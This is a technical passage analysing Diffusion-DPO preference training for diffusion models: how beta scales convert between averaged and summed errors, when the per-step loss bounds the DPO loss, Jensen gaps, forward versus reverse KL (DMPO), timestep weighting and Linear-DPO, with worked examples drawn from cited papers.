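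The size of the scales in use indicates that they are meant for averaged errors. A scale of 2,500 applied to summed errors would give the worked pair a margin of about 28,700. Nearly every draw would then produce either no gradient or the full one, depending only on the sign of the margin. To get a margin of 1.75 from summed errors, the scale has to be 2,500 divided by 16,384, or about 0.15.

That conversion changes what the scale means as a DPO coefficient. Before step 8, the factor in front of the summed errors is $\beta T w_t$, and its average over timesteps is $\beta$ times the sum of all the weights. That sum is roughly half the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest signal-to-noise ratios. If the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 1,000 to 0.005, the weights add up to about 6. Setting $6\beta$ equal to 0.15 gives a $\beta$ of about 0.025. This is only rough, because a constant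 weight does not match the ELBO's weight at any particular noise level. Still, it suggests that most of the contrast *Linear-DPO* draws between 2,500 and the much smaller coefficients of language models comes from a difference in units.

A scale for averaged errors therefore does not carry over from one model to another. The larger Stable Diffusion XL, working at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, has a code of 65,536 numbers, so the same scale of 2,500 amounts to 0.04 on summed errors. With a similar noise schedule, this gives a $\beta$ about a quarter as large, which ties the model less tightly to the reference. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization*, which also merges $T$ and the weight into its coefficient, uses 2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 6,000 for Stable Diffusion XL and 100 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These values alone do not show which model stays closest to its reference,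 because they belong to a different loss and the last model predicts a velocity instead of noise.

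## Which steps are bounds and which are not

Developers minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$ because they cannot compute the DPO loss on images. Several papers describe $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$ as an upper bound on the DPO loss, which would mean that making it small enough guarantees a low DPO loss. Three changes separate the two losses: the move from images to paths, the use of the noising process, and Jensen's inequality. Only Jensen's inequality always changes the loss in the same direction.

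The logistic loss at margin $u$ is $f(u) = -\log \sigma(u)$. It is convex and decreasing, and its slope lies between −1 and 0.

### From the image margin to the path margin

The derivation showed that the average log ratio over paths exceeds the image's log ratio by the KL divergence of the trained model's path posterior from the reference model's. Write $K_\theta(x_0)$ for this divergence. For a preference pair, the margin inside $\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}$ is

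$$m_\theta^{\text{path}} = m_\theta + K_\theta(x_0^w) - K_\theta(x_0^l) .$$

Each divergence is at least zero, but their difference can be positive or negative, so the path loss can be larger or smaller than the DPO loss even before any approximation.

People judged only the images, but the extra terms also let training change the margin by shifting probability between paths to the same image. If the image in the earlier two-path example is the winner and nothing else changes, the path margin rises from zero to 0.19, even though the trained model produces every image exactly as often as the reference.

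### The error from the noising process

Write $G_\theta(x_0)$ for the ELBO gap of the trained model at an image and $G_{\text{ref}}(x_0)$ for that of the reference. Let $\bar m_\theta$ be the surrogate margin averaged over all timesteps and noise, with the ELBO's own timestep weights and without the factor $\beta$. It equals the winner's gain in ELBO over the reference minus the loser's. Each ELBO is a log-probability minus a gap, so

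$$\bar m_\theta = m_\theta - \big[G_\theta(x_0^w) - G_{\text{ref}}(x_0^w)\big] + \big[G_\theta(x_0^l) - G_{\text{ref}}(x_0^l)\big].$$

The average surrogate margin is the true margin, minus the change in the winner's ELBO gap, plus the change in the loser's. This identity is exact, does not depend on Gaussian steps, and does not involve the divergences $K_\theta$. Sampling from the noising process replaces the path margin's error with a different one.

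The new error can reverse the order of a pair. Suppose the reference reaches the loser by two paths with probabilities 0.05 and 0.05, and the trained model reaches it with 0.10 and 0.02. The loser's total probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12, so its true log ratio is +0.18. The noising process uses both paths equally often, so the ELBO changes by $0.5 \log 2 + 0.5 \log 0.4$, or −0.11. If the probabilities of the winner's paths don't change, the true margin is −0.18 and the average surrogate margin is +0.11. The loss therefore improves even though training has made the rejected image more likely.

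A similar identity holds in reinforcement learning. *GenPO++* (2026), which trains control policies for simulated robots, analyzes flow policy optimization, a method that replaces the probability ratio between the new and old policies with a ratio of exponentiated ELBOs. This replacement equals the true ratio times $\exp(G_{\text{old}} - G_{\text{new}})$. *RoboFFT* (2026), which trains robot policies with such a ratio, also describes it as a likelihood ratio with a correction from the gap.

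*GenPO++* extends its proof to the gradient of the ELBO, which is $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta - \nabla_\theta G_\theta$. When an action has a worse-than-average outcome, the second term pushes the gap $G_\theta$ wider. At a point where the likelihood has zero gradient, the update changes only the gap and leaves the action's probability locally unchanged. The same applies to the loser of a preference pair, because the loss falls when its ELBO falls, whether or not its probability does.

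The error is zero at the start of training, when the trained model equals the reference. After that, it is zero only if the gap has changed by the same amount for $x_0^w$ and $x_0^l$. Because no gap is negative, the error $\bar m_\theta - m_\theta$ lies between $-G_\theta(x_0^w) - G_{\text{ref}}(x_0^l)$ and $G_\theta(x_0^l) + G_{\text{ref}}(x_0^w)$.

How large the gaps are depends on how well a model's network fits the model's own output. With many small steps, the average gap over images that the model itself generates is, apart from a small end term,

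$$\sum_t w_t\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon^*_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\epsilon^*_\theta$ is the best possible noise prediction for noised versions of those images. The gap vanishes when the network makes exactly this prediction. Ordinary diffusion training pushes a network toward the best prediction for its training images. Preference training has no such term, and it raises the denoising error on losers. *DPDP* (2026), a method that combines a diffusion planner with a policy trained on a learned value function, has a similar weak point. Part of its theory assumes that the policy's denoiser is correct for noised versions of its own actions, and its limitations section concedes that training with the value function does not guarantee this.

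A small mismatch is enough to matter. The earlier rough figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were 16,384 numbers per image, weights that add up to about 6 and a $\beta$ of 0.025. With these figures, if the network's prediction differs from the best one by an average squared amount of 0.0001 per number at every noise level, the gap is about 10. Multiplied by $\beta$, that is 0.25, which is the same effect as changing one of the four denoising errors by 0.0001. This only indicates the scale, because only changes in the gap count, and those of the winner and the loser may partly cancel.

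### What Jensen's inequality bounds

Jensen's inequality guarantees that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$ is at least $f(\beta \bar m_\theta)$, the loss at the average surrogate margin. The DPO loss for the same pair is $f(\beta m_\theta)$. Since the slope of $f$ is never steeper than −1, an error in the margin changes the loss by at most $\beta$ times the size of the error. This gives a bound that does hold:

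$$f(\beta m_\theta) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} + \beta \max(0,\, \bar m_\theta - m_\theta) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} + \beta\,\big[G_\theta(x_0^l) + G_{\text{ref}}(x_0^w)\big].$$

If the noising process makes the margin too small, the extra term is zero and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$ is an upper bound on the DPO loss, but the bound can fail if the process makes the margin too large. Checking whether the bound holds for a particular pair would require an upper limit on the gaps, and therefore an upper bound on log-probabilities, but the ELBO is only a lower bound.

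The example in which the loser has two paths shows an actual failure. The table uses $\beta = 1$ and leaves the winner unchanged. The last row takes the average over the loser's two paths outside the log-sigmoid.

| Loss | Margin | Value |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on images | −0.18 | 0.79 |
| Path loss | −0.42 | 0.93 |
| Loss with ELBO differences | +0.11 | 0.64 |
| Average outside the log-sigmoid | −0.69 or +0.92 | 0.72 |

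Jensen's inequality holds, since 0.72 is more than 0.64. But 0.72 is less than both the DPO loss and the path loss, so it is not an upper bound on either. This two-path example is not a diffusion model, but the derivation uses Gaussian steps only after it applies Jensen's inequality, so any proof of the upper bound at that stage would have to cover this example too.

Published descriptions differ in how much they claim. *Linear-DPO* claims a bound only on the substituted loss, while Kim and colleagues claim one on the original loss. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) separates the two operations, first using Jensen's inequality to obtain an upper bound on the path loss and then using diffusion losses to approximate the log-probabilities of the steps. *DPDP* notes that a difference of two bounds equals the log-density difference only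 when their gaps cancel, yet it calls its diffusion loss a variational upper bound on the exact preference objective.

Lai and colleagues apply Jensen's inequality twice, first to move the average over paths outside the log-sigmoid and then to do the same for the average over timesteps. Up to that point, the paths come from the model's path posterior and the bound on the path loss is valid. They call this bound tractable, although a page earlier they list sampling those paths as an obstacle. Their practical loss uses images with added noise instead, and they don't mention that this changes the distribution. It also drops the log-sigmoid and minimizes the weighted difference of denoising errors. This linear loss has no Jensen gap, and near a zero margin its gradient matches that of the logistic loss up to a constant factor. But it doesn't flatten when the winner is well ahead, and it has no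 minimum because the loser's error can grow without limit.

### The size of the Jensen gap

Let $M$ be the scaled margin for one random timestep and one draw of noise, and $m$ its average. The second derivative of $f$ is $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$, so a Taylor expansion around the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(M)] - f(m) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,\mathrm{Var}(M).$$

The product $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$ has its maximum of 1/4 at $m = 0$, so the Jensen gap never exceeds one eighth of the variance of $M$, whatever the distribution of $M$. For the worked pair in the derivation, with margins of 1.75 and −0.5, the second-order estimate of the gap is 0.144 and the exact value is 0.138.

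The approximation gets worse when the margins spread widely. Suppose $M$ is +6 or −4 with equal probability. The loss at the average margin of 1 is 0.31. The loss is almost zero at +6 and 4.02 at −4, so the average loss is 2.01. The exact gap between the average loss and the loss at the average margin is 1.70, but the approximation, with a variance of 25, gives 2.46. At a scale of 2,500, this spread corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.002 in the combined difference of averaged denoising errors, about 2 percent of an error of 0.1.

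The spread also affects the gradient, which contains the factor $\sigma(-m)$. This factor is 0.27 at the average margin of 1, 0.002 at +6 and 0.98 at −4. Almost the whole update therefore comes from the draw with the wrong sign, even though the pair is in the right order on average. DPO requires the total over the path to favor the winner, whereas $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$ also penalizes each timestep and noise draw at which the loser comes out ahead.

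The variance grows with the square of the scale $B$, so doubling $B$ roughly quadruples the gap as long as the average margin stays near zero. Averaging several draws inside the log-sigmoid reduces the gap. With four independent draws from the +6 and −4 example, the average loss falls from 2.01 to 0.80, but this takes four times as many network runs. Using the same noise for both images can also reduce the variance. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so shared noise helps when the winner's and the loser's error differences rise and fall together. Lai and colleagues share the noise for this reason. These measures do not affect the error from the noising process. They only bring $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$ closer to the loss with ELBO differences, which may itself be too low.

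*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) uses $S_\theta$ for an image's average improvement in denoising error over the reference, and $s_\theta$ for the improvement at one timestep with one draw of noise. In its account, the ideal Diffusion-DPO loss compares the winner's $S_\theta$ with the loser's, and training estimates this by sampling. On average, the sampled loss exceeds the ideal one by the Jensen gap. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) proves for diffusion language models that the variance of the estimated margin puts an upper bound on the corresponding bias.

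### Whether the losses share a minimizer

A loss that is not an upper bound could still lead to the right model if its minimum were in the right place. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the data cover every possible pair, and the model can represent any distribution over paths. For a reward that depends only on the final image, the optimal path distribution from step 2 is $p^*(x_{0:T}) = p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}) \exp(r(x_0)/\beta)/Z$. Its log ratio to the reference is $r(x_0)/\beta - \log Z$ on every path that ends in $x_0$, so averaging over the path posterior gives the same result as averaging over the noising process. The true margin, the path margin and the average surrogate margin all equal the difference in rewards divided by $\beta$. This model minimizes the DPO loss, the path loss and the loss with ELBO differences.

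The loss with ELBO differences can have more than one minimizer. Minimizing the DPO loss determines every log-probability up to a common constant, and the constant is determined because probabilities sum to one. Minimizing the loss with ELBO differences likewise determines the ELBOs up to a constant, but exponentiated ELBOs can sum to less than one, so the constant is not determined.

Consider a generator with only two images, A and B, each reached by two paths that the noising process uses equally often. The reference gives all four paths a probability of 0.25, and people have no preference between A and B, so the DPO optimum produces each image half the time. Suppose the trained model instead gives the two paths to A probabilities of 0.2 and 0.2, and the two paths to B probabilities of 0.524 and 0.076. Both images then have an ELBO of log 0.4, so the surrogate margin is zero and the loss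 is at its minimum, but the model produces A 40 percent of the time and B 60 percent.

This loss also stays the same when every ELBO drops by the same amount, because the differences between them do not change. Park and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the KL penalty in Diffusion-DPO did not preserve the original model's abilities well enough, so they added a separate penalty on changes in the network's output for pure noise. Their finding is consistent with the loss not penalizing a uniform drop in the ELBOs, though they did not test this explanation.

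The loss that developers actually minimize, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$, does not in general have its minimum at $p^*$. Take two images, a and b, and let $P$ be the fraction of people who prefer a. With enough data, the average gradient for the pair is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P - \sigma(M))\,\nabla_\theta M\big],$$

where $M$ is the scaled margin of a over b at one draw. If 73 percent of people prefer a, the right average margin is 1, and the margins +6 and −4 have exactly this average. The loss with ELBO differences would leave the pair alone. Under $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$, the factor $P - \sigma(M)$ is −0.27 for the draw at +6 and 0.71 for the draw at −4. These pulls have no general reason to cancel.

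They would disappear if every draw had a margin of exactly 1, but no network can achieve this. At the highest noise level, both noisy images are pure noise, so the network cannot distinguish a from b, and the margin there averages zero for any $\theta$. The minimum of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$ is therefore a compromise between noise levels whenever people prefer one image to the other. A more flexible network would not fix this, because the input at that noise level contains no information about which image it came from.

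Kawata, Oko and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models*, avoid the substitution by first minimizing the DPO loss over probability distributions and then constructing a sampler for the resulting distribution. Their convergence guarantees apply to this procedure, which they tried on synthetic and image data.

### The forward-KL theorem

In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization* (DMPO), Li and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, path-level preference training minimizes a forward KL divergence. The forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{model})$ averages over the target's outputs and is large if the model rarely produces something the target often produces, so a model that cannot match the target tends to spread out to cover all of it. The reverse divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\,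 \text{target})$ averages over the model's outputs and favors a model that concentrates on one region where the target has high probability. Both are zero when the model and target agree, so the direction affects the optimum only if the model is too limited to match the target.

The theorem concerns two distributions over paths:

$$\hat p^* \propto p_{\text{ref}} \exp(r), \qquad \hat p_\theta \propto p_\theta^{\,\beta}\, p_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\beta} .$$

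It states that the gradient of the preference loss equals the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p^* \,\|\, \hat p_\theta)$. The proof has three parts.

1. Replace the pair with $K$ paths drawn from the reference model, and replace the sigmoid with a softmax, which gives each path a share proportional to $(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})^\beta$.
2. Replace the recorded choice with soft labels, in which each path's share is proportional to $\exp(r)$. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of shares.
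3. Let $K$ go to infinity. The sums in the denominators become $K$ times averages over the reference model, and the cross-entropy becomes the forward KL divergence plus a constant.

Actual preference data contain two images per comparison. According to Lai and colleagues, the logistic loss for pairs minimizes the forward KL divergence between the distribution of people's choices and the choice probabilities that the rewards imply. This result doesn't require the number of images per comparison to go to infinity. The divergence is computed for each comparison over its two possible outcomes, so it leads to the optimal image distribution only through the Bradley–Terry argument.

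The samples also don't come from the reference model. Li and colleagues trained on 851,293 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of people's choices between generated images. They say the images come from a test version of Stable Diffusion XL and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned relative of Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the reference models in their experiments are other versions of these generators. If the samples come from a distribution $\mu$ instead of the reference, the same calculation gives a forward KL divergence between $\mu$ reweighted by $\exp(r)$ and $\mu$ reweighted by $(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})^\beta$. A sufficiently flexible model still has the same optimum wherever $\mu$ has samples. A less flexible model is most accurate on images that are common in the dataset, rather than on those the reference model tends to produce.

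The theorem's loss also generally differs from the Diffusion-DPO path loss. The theorem's loss uses the log ratio of each sampled path separately, while the Diffusion-DPO path loss averages the log ratio over the trained model's path posterior before applying the log-sigmoid. The two agree if the log ratio is the same on every path to an image, as it is for $p^*$.

Even under the theorem's conditions, the divergence involves $\hat p_\theta$ rather than the model $p_\theta$, and the two are the same only at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.025$, the logarithm of $\hat p_\theta$ is, up to a constant, a weighted average of the log-probabilities under the trained model (2.5 percent) and the reference (97.5 percent). If $\hat p_\theta$ tends to spread out, that does not necessarily mean the generated images will too.

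Li and colleagues extend the theorem to practical training by arguing that the per-step loss is an upper bound, so Diffusion-DPO "similarly performs forward KL minimization". This does not follow, because an upper bound can have a different gradient and a different minimizer from the quantity it bounds. The per-step loss is also no longer an upper bound once the noising process is substituted.

One can, however, repeat the proof with the later losses. With images drawn from the reference model and ELBO differences in the softmax, the limit is the forward KL divergence from the optimal reweighted image distribution to

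$$\tilde p_\theta(x_0) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x_0) \exp\!\big(\beta\,[\text{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) - \text{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}(x_0)]\big).$$

So a forward KL result still holds under the noising process, but no sampler draws from the distribution it fits. In the example with images A and B, $\tilde p_\theta$ is an even split, which is a perfect match, while the generator produces 40 and 60 percent. After Jensen's inequality, the limit becomes an average of forward divergences, one for each timestep. Each has its own fitted distribution over images and noise, and none of these is the distribution of generated images.

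Wang and colleagues define a distribution of the same form, which reweights the reference by the exponential of the average denoising improvement, and they prove a bound on its KL divergence from the reference. They assume that the improvement approximates a scaled log ratio and describe the result as intuition, not an exact guarantee. The bound applies to the reweighted distribution and extends to generated images only as far as that assumption holds.

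### The reverse-KL alternative

DMPO replaces the forward divergence with the reverse one. For a pair with scaled margin $u$, the loss is

$$\sigma(u) \log \frac{\sigma(u)}{1 - \alpha} + \sigma(-u) \log \frac{\sigma(-u)}{\alpha},$$

where the smoothing constant $\alpha$ is the probability that the label is wrong. A second theorem states that this loss has the same gradient, up to sign, as the reinforcement learning objective on paths. It needs many samples from the reference model, and it needs $\beta = 1$. The experiments are far from that value. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the scale of 2,000 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.02 if the errors are averages, and to more than 300 if they are sums, as in the paper's printed code.

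The loss differs from DPO in its gradient as well as in the direction of the divergence. Its derivative with respect to the margin $u$ is $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)(u - u^*)$, so the loss is lowest at $u^* = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. This is 4.6 for $\alpha = 0.01$, the setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL. Training pulls margins above 4.6 back down, whereas the DPO loss on a recorded choice keeps falling as the margin grows. The gradient magnitude is 1.15 at a margin of zero, compared with 0.5 for DPO, but only 0.15 at a margin of −4, compared with 0.98. Draws with a badly wrong margin therefore have much less influence than under DPO.

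Jensen's inequality is less justified in DMPO than in Diffusion-DPO. Li and colleagues assume that training keeps the margin where the loss is convex, which for $\alpha = 0.01$ is only between about −0.4 and 5.6. But Jensen's inequality requires the loss to be convex over the margins of individual draws, not only over the values their average takes during training. The draw with a margin of −0.5 in the earlier worked pair falls outside the interval. So DMPO's final loss lacks the one valid bound in the Diffusion-DPO derivation, unless the margins vary very little.

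Li and colleagues illustrated the intended difference with a two-dimensional experiment, using a small diffusion model trained on a Gaussian centered at (3, 3). Of the preferred points, 60 percent came from a Gaussian centered at (4.3, 4.3) and 40 percent from one centered at (1.8, 1.8). The rejected points came from a Gaussian centered at (4.5, 0.8). Samples from the Diffusion-DPO model avoided the rejected region and spread over the rest, while samples from the DMPO model gathered around the larger preferred group. Whether that is better depends on the goal, since a model that reproduced the preferred data would place 40 percent of its samples in the smaller group, where the DMPO model places few.

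DMPO scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on images. The table gives average scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts from PickScore and ImageReward, two networks that predict human preferences. "Fine-tuning" means supervised training without a preference loss.

| Model | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2066 | −0.15 | 0.2203 | 0.51 |
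| Fine-tuning | 0.2124 | 0.50 | 0.2224 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2106 | 0.08 | 0.2256 | 0.76 |
| DMPO | 0.2165 | 0.54 | 0.2264 | 0.86 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DMPO's image had a higher PickScore than Diffusion-DPO's for 73 percent of these prompts. On Stable Diffusion XL the figure was only 51.5 percent, and a network that rates visual appeal scored Diffusion-DPO's image higher more often than DMPO's. In a user study with 100 prompts and 1,500 judgments, people preferred the DMPO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to all the alternatives.

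These results support DMPO as a training method, but they do not show that the direction of the KL divergence caused the gains. The finite target of 4.6 and the weaker response to badly wrong margins could also explain them. The training runs were also not matched. Li and colleagues used the publicly released Diffusion-DPO models for these two generators, but trained DMPO themselves and evaluated the best version from training.

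The results also don't support the simple explanation that forward KL makes Diffusion-DPO weak. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a bound on a forward KL divergence too, yet on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it beat Diffusion-DPO on all five automatic scores for all three sets of prompts. On Stable Diffusion XL, Diffusion-DPO beat supervised fine-tuning on all of them. The loss formula was the same for both generators, so its form alone cannot explain the reversal.

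## How the loss weights timesteps

Diffusion-DPO draws timesteps uniformly and multiplies every difference of denoising errors by the same scale $B$, but noise levels still don't count equally. The constant replaces the evidence lower bound's weight, which varies greatly with the timestep, and this substitution is fixed before training starts. The log-sigmoid adds a second weighting that changes as the model learns.

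### ELBO weights against a constant

If step $t$ adds noise of variance $b_t$, the weight $w_t$ that the evidence lower bound (ELBO) gives to the denoising error can be written as

$$w_t = \frac{b_t}{2(1-b_t)\,\sigma_{t-1}^2},$$

so the weight compares the noise that a step adds with the noise already there. It is largest at the start, when the image is almost clean. In the standard linear schedule, $b_t$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. The weights then add up to about 10.2, and a constant with the same total would be 0.0102 per step.

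| Timestep | Signal-to-noise ratio | ELBO weight | ELBO weight ÷ constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,546 | 0.600 | 59 |
| 10 | 527 | 0.086 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 0.0103 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 0.085 | 0.0055 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0102 | 1.0 |

The ELBO's weight is lowest near step 350, at about 0.005, so a constant weight gives relatively more weight than the ELBO to the middle and upper noise levels and less to the lowest. Steps 2 to 100 have 39 percent of the total weight under the ELBO but only 10 percent under the constant.

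Stable Diffusion uses a variant of this schedule that starts at 0.00085 and ends at 0.012. The weights follow nearly the same pattern: 0.50 at step 2, 0.0067 at step 100, 0.0033 at step 500 and 0.0061 at step 1,000, compared with a constant of 0.0065.

*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) interprets a timestep weight as a separate $\beta$ for each noise level. Under that reading, a constant scale $B$ on summed errors implies $\beta_t = B/(T w_t)$. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a scale of 2,500 on averaged errors, $\beta_t$ is 0.0003 at step 2, 0.023 at step 100, 0.046 at step 500 and 0.025 at step 1,000. Diffusion-DPO thus penalizes departures from the reference model far less at the lowest noise levels than the derivation prescribes.

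### What the constant gives up

With a constant weight, the average surrogate margin weights the denoising errors differently from the difference in ELBO gains, so the two can differ on which image is ahead. Suppose training has moved the winner ahead of the loser by one unit of denoising error at every step above 100, but two units behind at every step up to 100. With the linear schedule, the ELBO-weighted average is $0.61 - 0.78 = -0.17$, which puts the loser ahead, while the constant-weighted average is $0.9 - 0.2 = +0.7$.

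Using a constant weight also changes which model minimizes the loss. At the optimal model $p^*$, a constant-weighted margin generally does not equal the difference in rewards divided by $\beta$, even with unlimited noise draws and the averages taken inside the log-sigmoid.

In ordinary diffusion training, some weighted losses still have a likelihood interpretation. In *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, Kingma and Gao (2023) divide each loss's weight by the ELBO's weight. If this relative weight never falls as the noise increases, the loss is equivalent to an average of negative ELBOs for noisy copies of the image. The proof uses integration by parts, which *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) explains in detail.

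A constant weight on noise errors does not meet the condition under the linear schedule. The relative weight at each step is the reciprocal of the table's last column, so it rises from 0.02 at step 2 to about 2 near step 350, then falls back to 1. Some of the noisy copies' ELBOs therefore have negative coefficients in the resulting sum. Kingma and Gao report the same failure for the cosine schedule, another common choice.

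The condition holds for flow-matching models with a constant weight on velocity errors, because the relative weight is then $t/(1-t)$, which increases with $t$. For such a model, the average surrogate margin is the ELBO gain on noisy copies of the winner minus the gain on noisy copies of the loser. This quantity is coherent, although the preferences came from people comparing the clean images.

### The case for a constant

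The main argument for constant weights comes from ordinary diffusion training, where they produce better images. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* explains that removing a very small amount of noise is easy, and that constant weights give this task less weight than the variational bound does, which lets the network concentrate on harder cases. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) adds an optimization argument. Training directly on the variational bound gave much noisier gradients than training on a hybrid loss, and the hybrid loss reached better log-likelihoods on the training set in the same time. After importance sampling reduced the gradient noise, training on the bound gave the best log-likelihoods.

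According to *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025), models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse image quality as measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. But Kingma and Gao obtained competitive image quality on ImageNet with weightings that satisfy their condition, so a weighting doesn't have to violate it to produce good images.

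All of this supports using a constant weight to make good images. But DPO uses the log-probability to infer how much a model prefers one image to another, and better samples don't make the constant-weighted sum a better estimate of that preference.

A stronger argument for omitting $w_t$ applies only to the preference loss, where the weight is inside the log-sigmoid. Restoring it would multiply the margin at step 2 by 77 for Stable Diffusion. Nearly every draw at that step would then produce either no gradient or the full one, and the Jensen gap would grow with the variance.

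There is a way around this that keeps the ELBO. Let $W$ be the sum of the weights and $a_t$ the winner's improvement in denoising error minus the loser's. Then

$$\sum_t w_t\, a_t = W\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim w_t/W}\,[a_t] .$$

Drawing timesteps in proportion to $w_t$ and scaling the summed errors by a constant $\beta W$ gives a per-draw loss that is still an upper bound on the loss computed from ELBO differences. For Stable Diffusion, about 42 percent of the draws would come from the first 100 steps. In ordinary training, weighting a timestep more heavily has the same average effect as drawing it more often, but in preference training the effects differ because only the weight changes how soon the sigmoid saturates.

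### A test on a video model

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of fixed weightings in preference training. It adapted Diffusion-DPO to an internal flow-matching video model, with time running from 0 (clean) to 1 (noise). The noise error in such a model is $(1-t)^2$ times the velocity error, so Diffusion-DPO's constant weight on noise errors becomes a weight of $(1-t)^2$ on velocity errors. The paper compared this weighting with a constant weight on velocity errors.

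Neither version has the ELBO's weight, which is $(1-t)/t$ on velocity errors. Only the proportions within each row of this table matter.

| Weight on velocity errors | $t = 0.1$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Constant on noise errors | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Constant on velocity errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A reward model trained on human judgments both labeled the training pairs and scored the results. On one prompt set, the model trained with a constant weight on velocity errors produced videos that matched the prompt better than the original model's in 68 percent of comparisons, against 28 percent with the $(1-t)^2$ weight. The $(1-t)^2$ version did better on motion, winning 91 percent of comparisons against 81 percent. But its overall score on VBench, a separate video benchmark, was 80.9, compared with 83.2 for the original model and 83.4 for the constant-weight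 version. When the training pairs reflected prompt matching alone, the constant weight again won on all three prompt sets.

The choice of weighting matters, and copying Diffusion-DPO's constant to a flow-matching model can make results worse. The experiment did not include the ELBO's own weight. Liu and colleagues blame the small $\beta_t$ at high noise, which they say lets the model drift there and exploit flaws in the reward. But a small $\beta_t$ also shrinks the gradient at those noise levels, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

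### Weights that change during training

In the loss gradient, each draw of a timestep and noise has the factor $B\,\sigma(-\hat m_t)$, where $\hat m_t$ is that draw's surrogate margin. The second weighting is the sigmoid $\sigma(-\hat m_t)$, the derivative of the log-sigmoid. The *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) gives the same sigmoid factor for preference training of a video model.

Before Jensen's inequality is applied, the average over timesteps is inside the log-sigmoid, so every timestep of a pair shares one factor, $\sigma(-\bar m)$, where $\bar m$ is the scaled average margin. With a shared factor, the fixed weighting alone sets the relative weights of the noise levels. In the loss that developers use, each draw has its own factor. These factors all start at 0.5, when every margin is zero, and then differ as the margins do.

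The separation favors noise levels where the error differences are small. Suppose that after some training the winner is ahead by 0.0010 at a low noise level and by 0.0001 at a high one. With a scale of 2,500, the margins are 2.5 and 0.25, and the sigmoid factors are 0.08 and 0.44. Noise-prediction errors are largest and can change most at low noise, so those timesteps tend to saturate first. But a low-noise draw with the pair in the wrong order has a large negative margin and a factor close to 1. This shift depends on the margins reached during training, so restoring the ELBO's weights would not stop it.

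*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) studies the two roles of the coefficient in this gradient for language models. The coefficient sets how quickly the sigmoid saturates, and it multiplies the whole update. In runs with a four-billion-parameter model and plain gradient descent, the size of the first gradient was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2 percent across a 20-fold range. The model moved furthest from the reference at an intermediate $\beta$. Very small values left it almost where it started, although DPO theory associates a small $\beta$ with a large departure.

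Dividing the loss by $\beta$ removes the second role without moving the minimum. As $\beta \to 0$, the divided loss becomes linear in the margin, so it never saturates. Kruzhilov found that version less stable in training. AdamW partly hides the problem because it divides each parameter's update by a running measure of that parameter's gradient size, which largely cancels any factor common to all draws. It can't correct an imbalance between timesteps, because that measure mixes all of them.

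### Linear-DPO

*Linear-DPO* attributes volatile updates and learning rates near $10^{-8}$ to the large scale, and it raises two other objections to the sigmoid weight. First, the scale also controls saturation, so one can't tune saturation and update size separately. Second, the sigmoid stops updates once the winner is ahead, although the image may still have small defects that further training could correct.

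The learning-rate argument is weaker than it looks. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained Diffusion-DPO with a scale of 5,000 and AdamW. Their main text gives a learning rate of $2.048 \times 10^{-8}$, but their appendix defines the effective rate as $10^{-8}$ times the batch size of 2,048, which is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. If the appendix is right, their rate was higher than the $5 \times 10^{-6}$ that Li and colleagues use for Linear-DPO, though their batch was also 16 times as large. They did find little room to raise the rate, since the model collapsed at five times that value.

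Linear-DPO makes three changes.

1. It removes the scale in front of the sigmoid, as Kruzhilov does, and keeps it only inside.
2. It replaces the sigmoid factor $\sigma(-\hat m)$ with $0.5 - 0.2\,\hat m$, limited to values between 0.01 and 1.
3. It replaces the frozen reference with a moving average of the trained model. After each update, the reference keeps 99.5 percent of its old parameters and takes 0.5 percent from the trained model.

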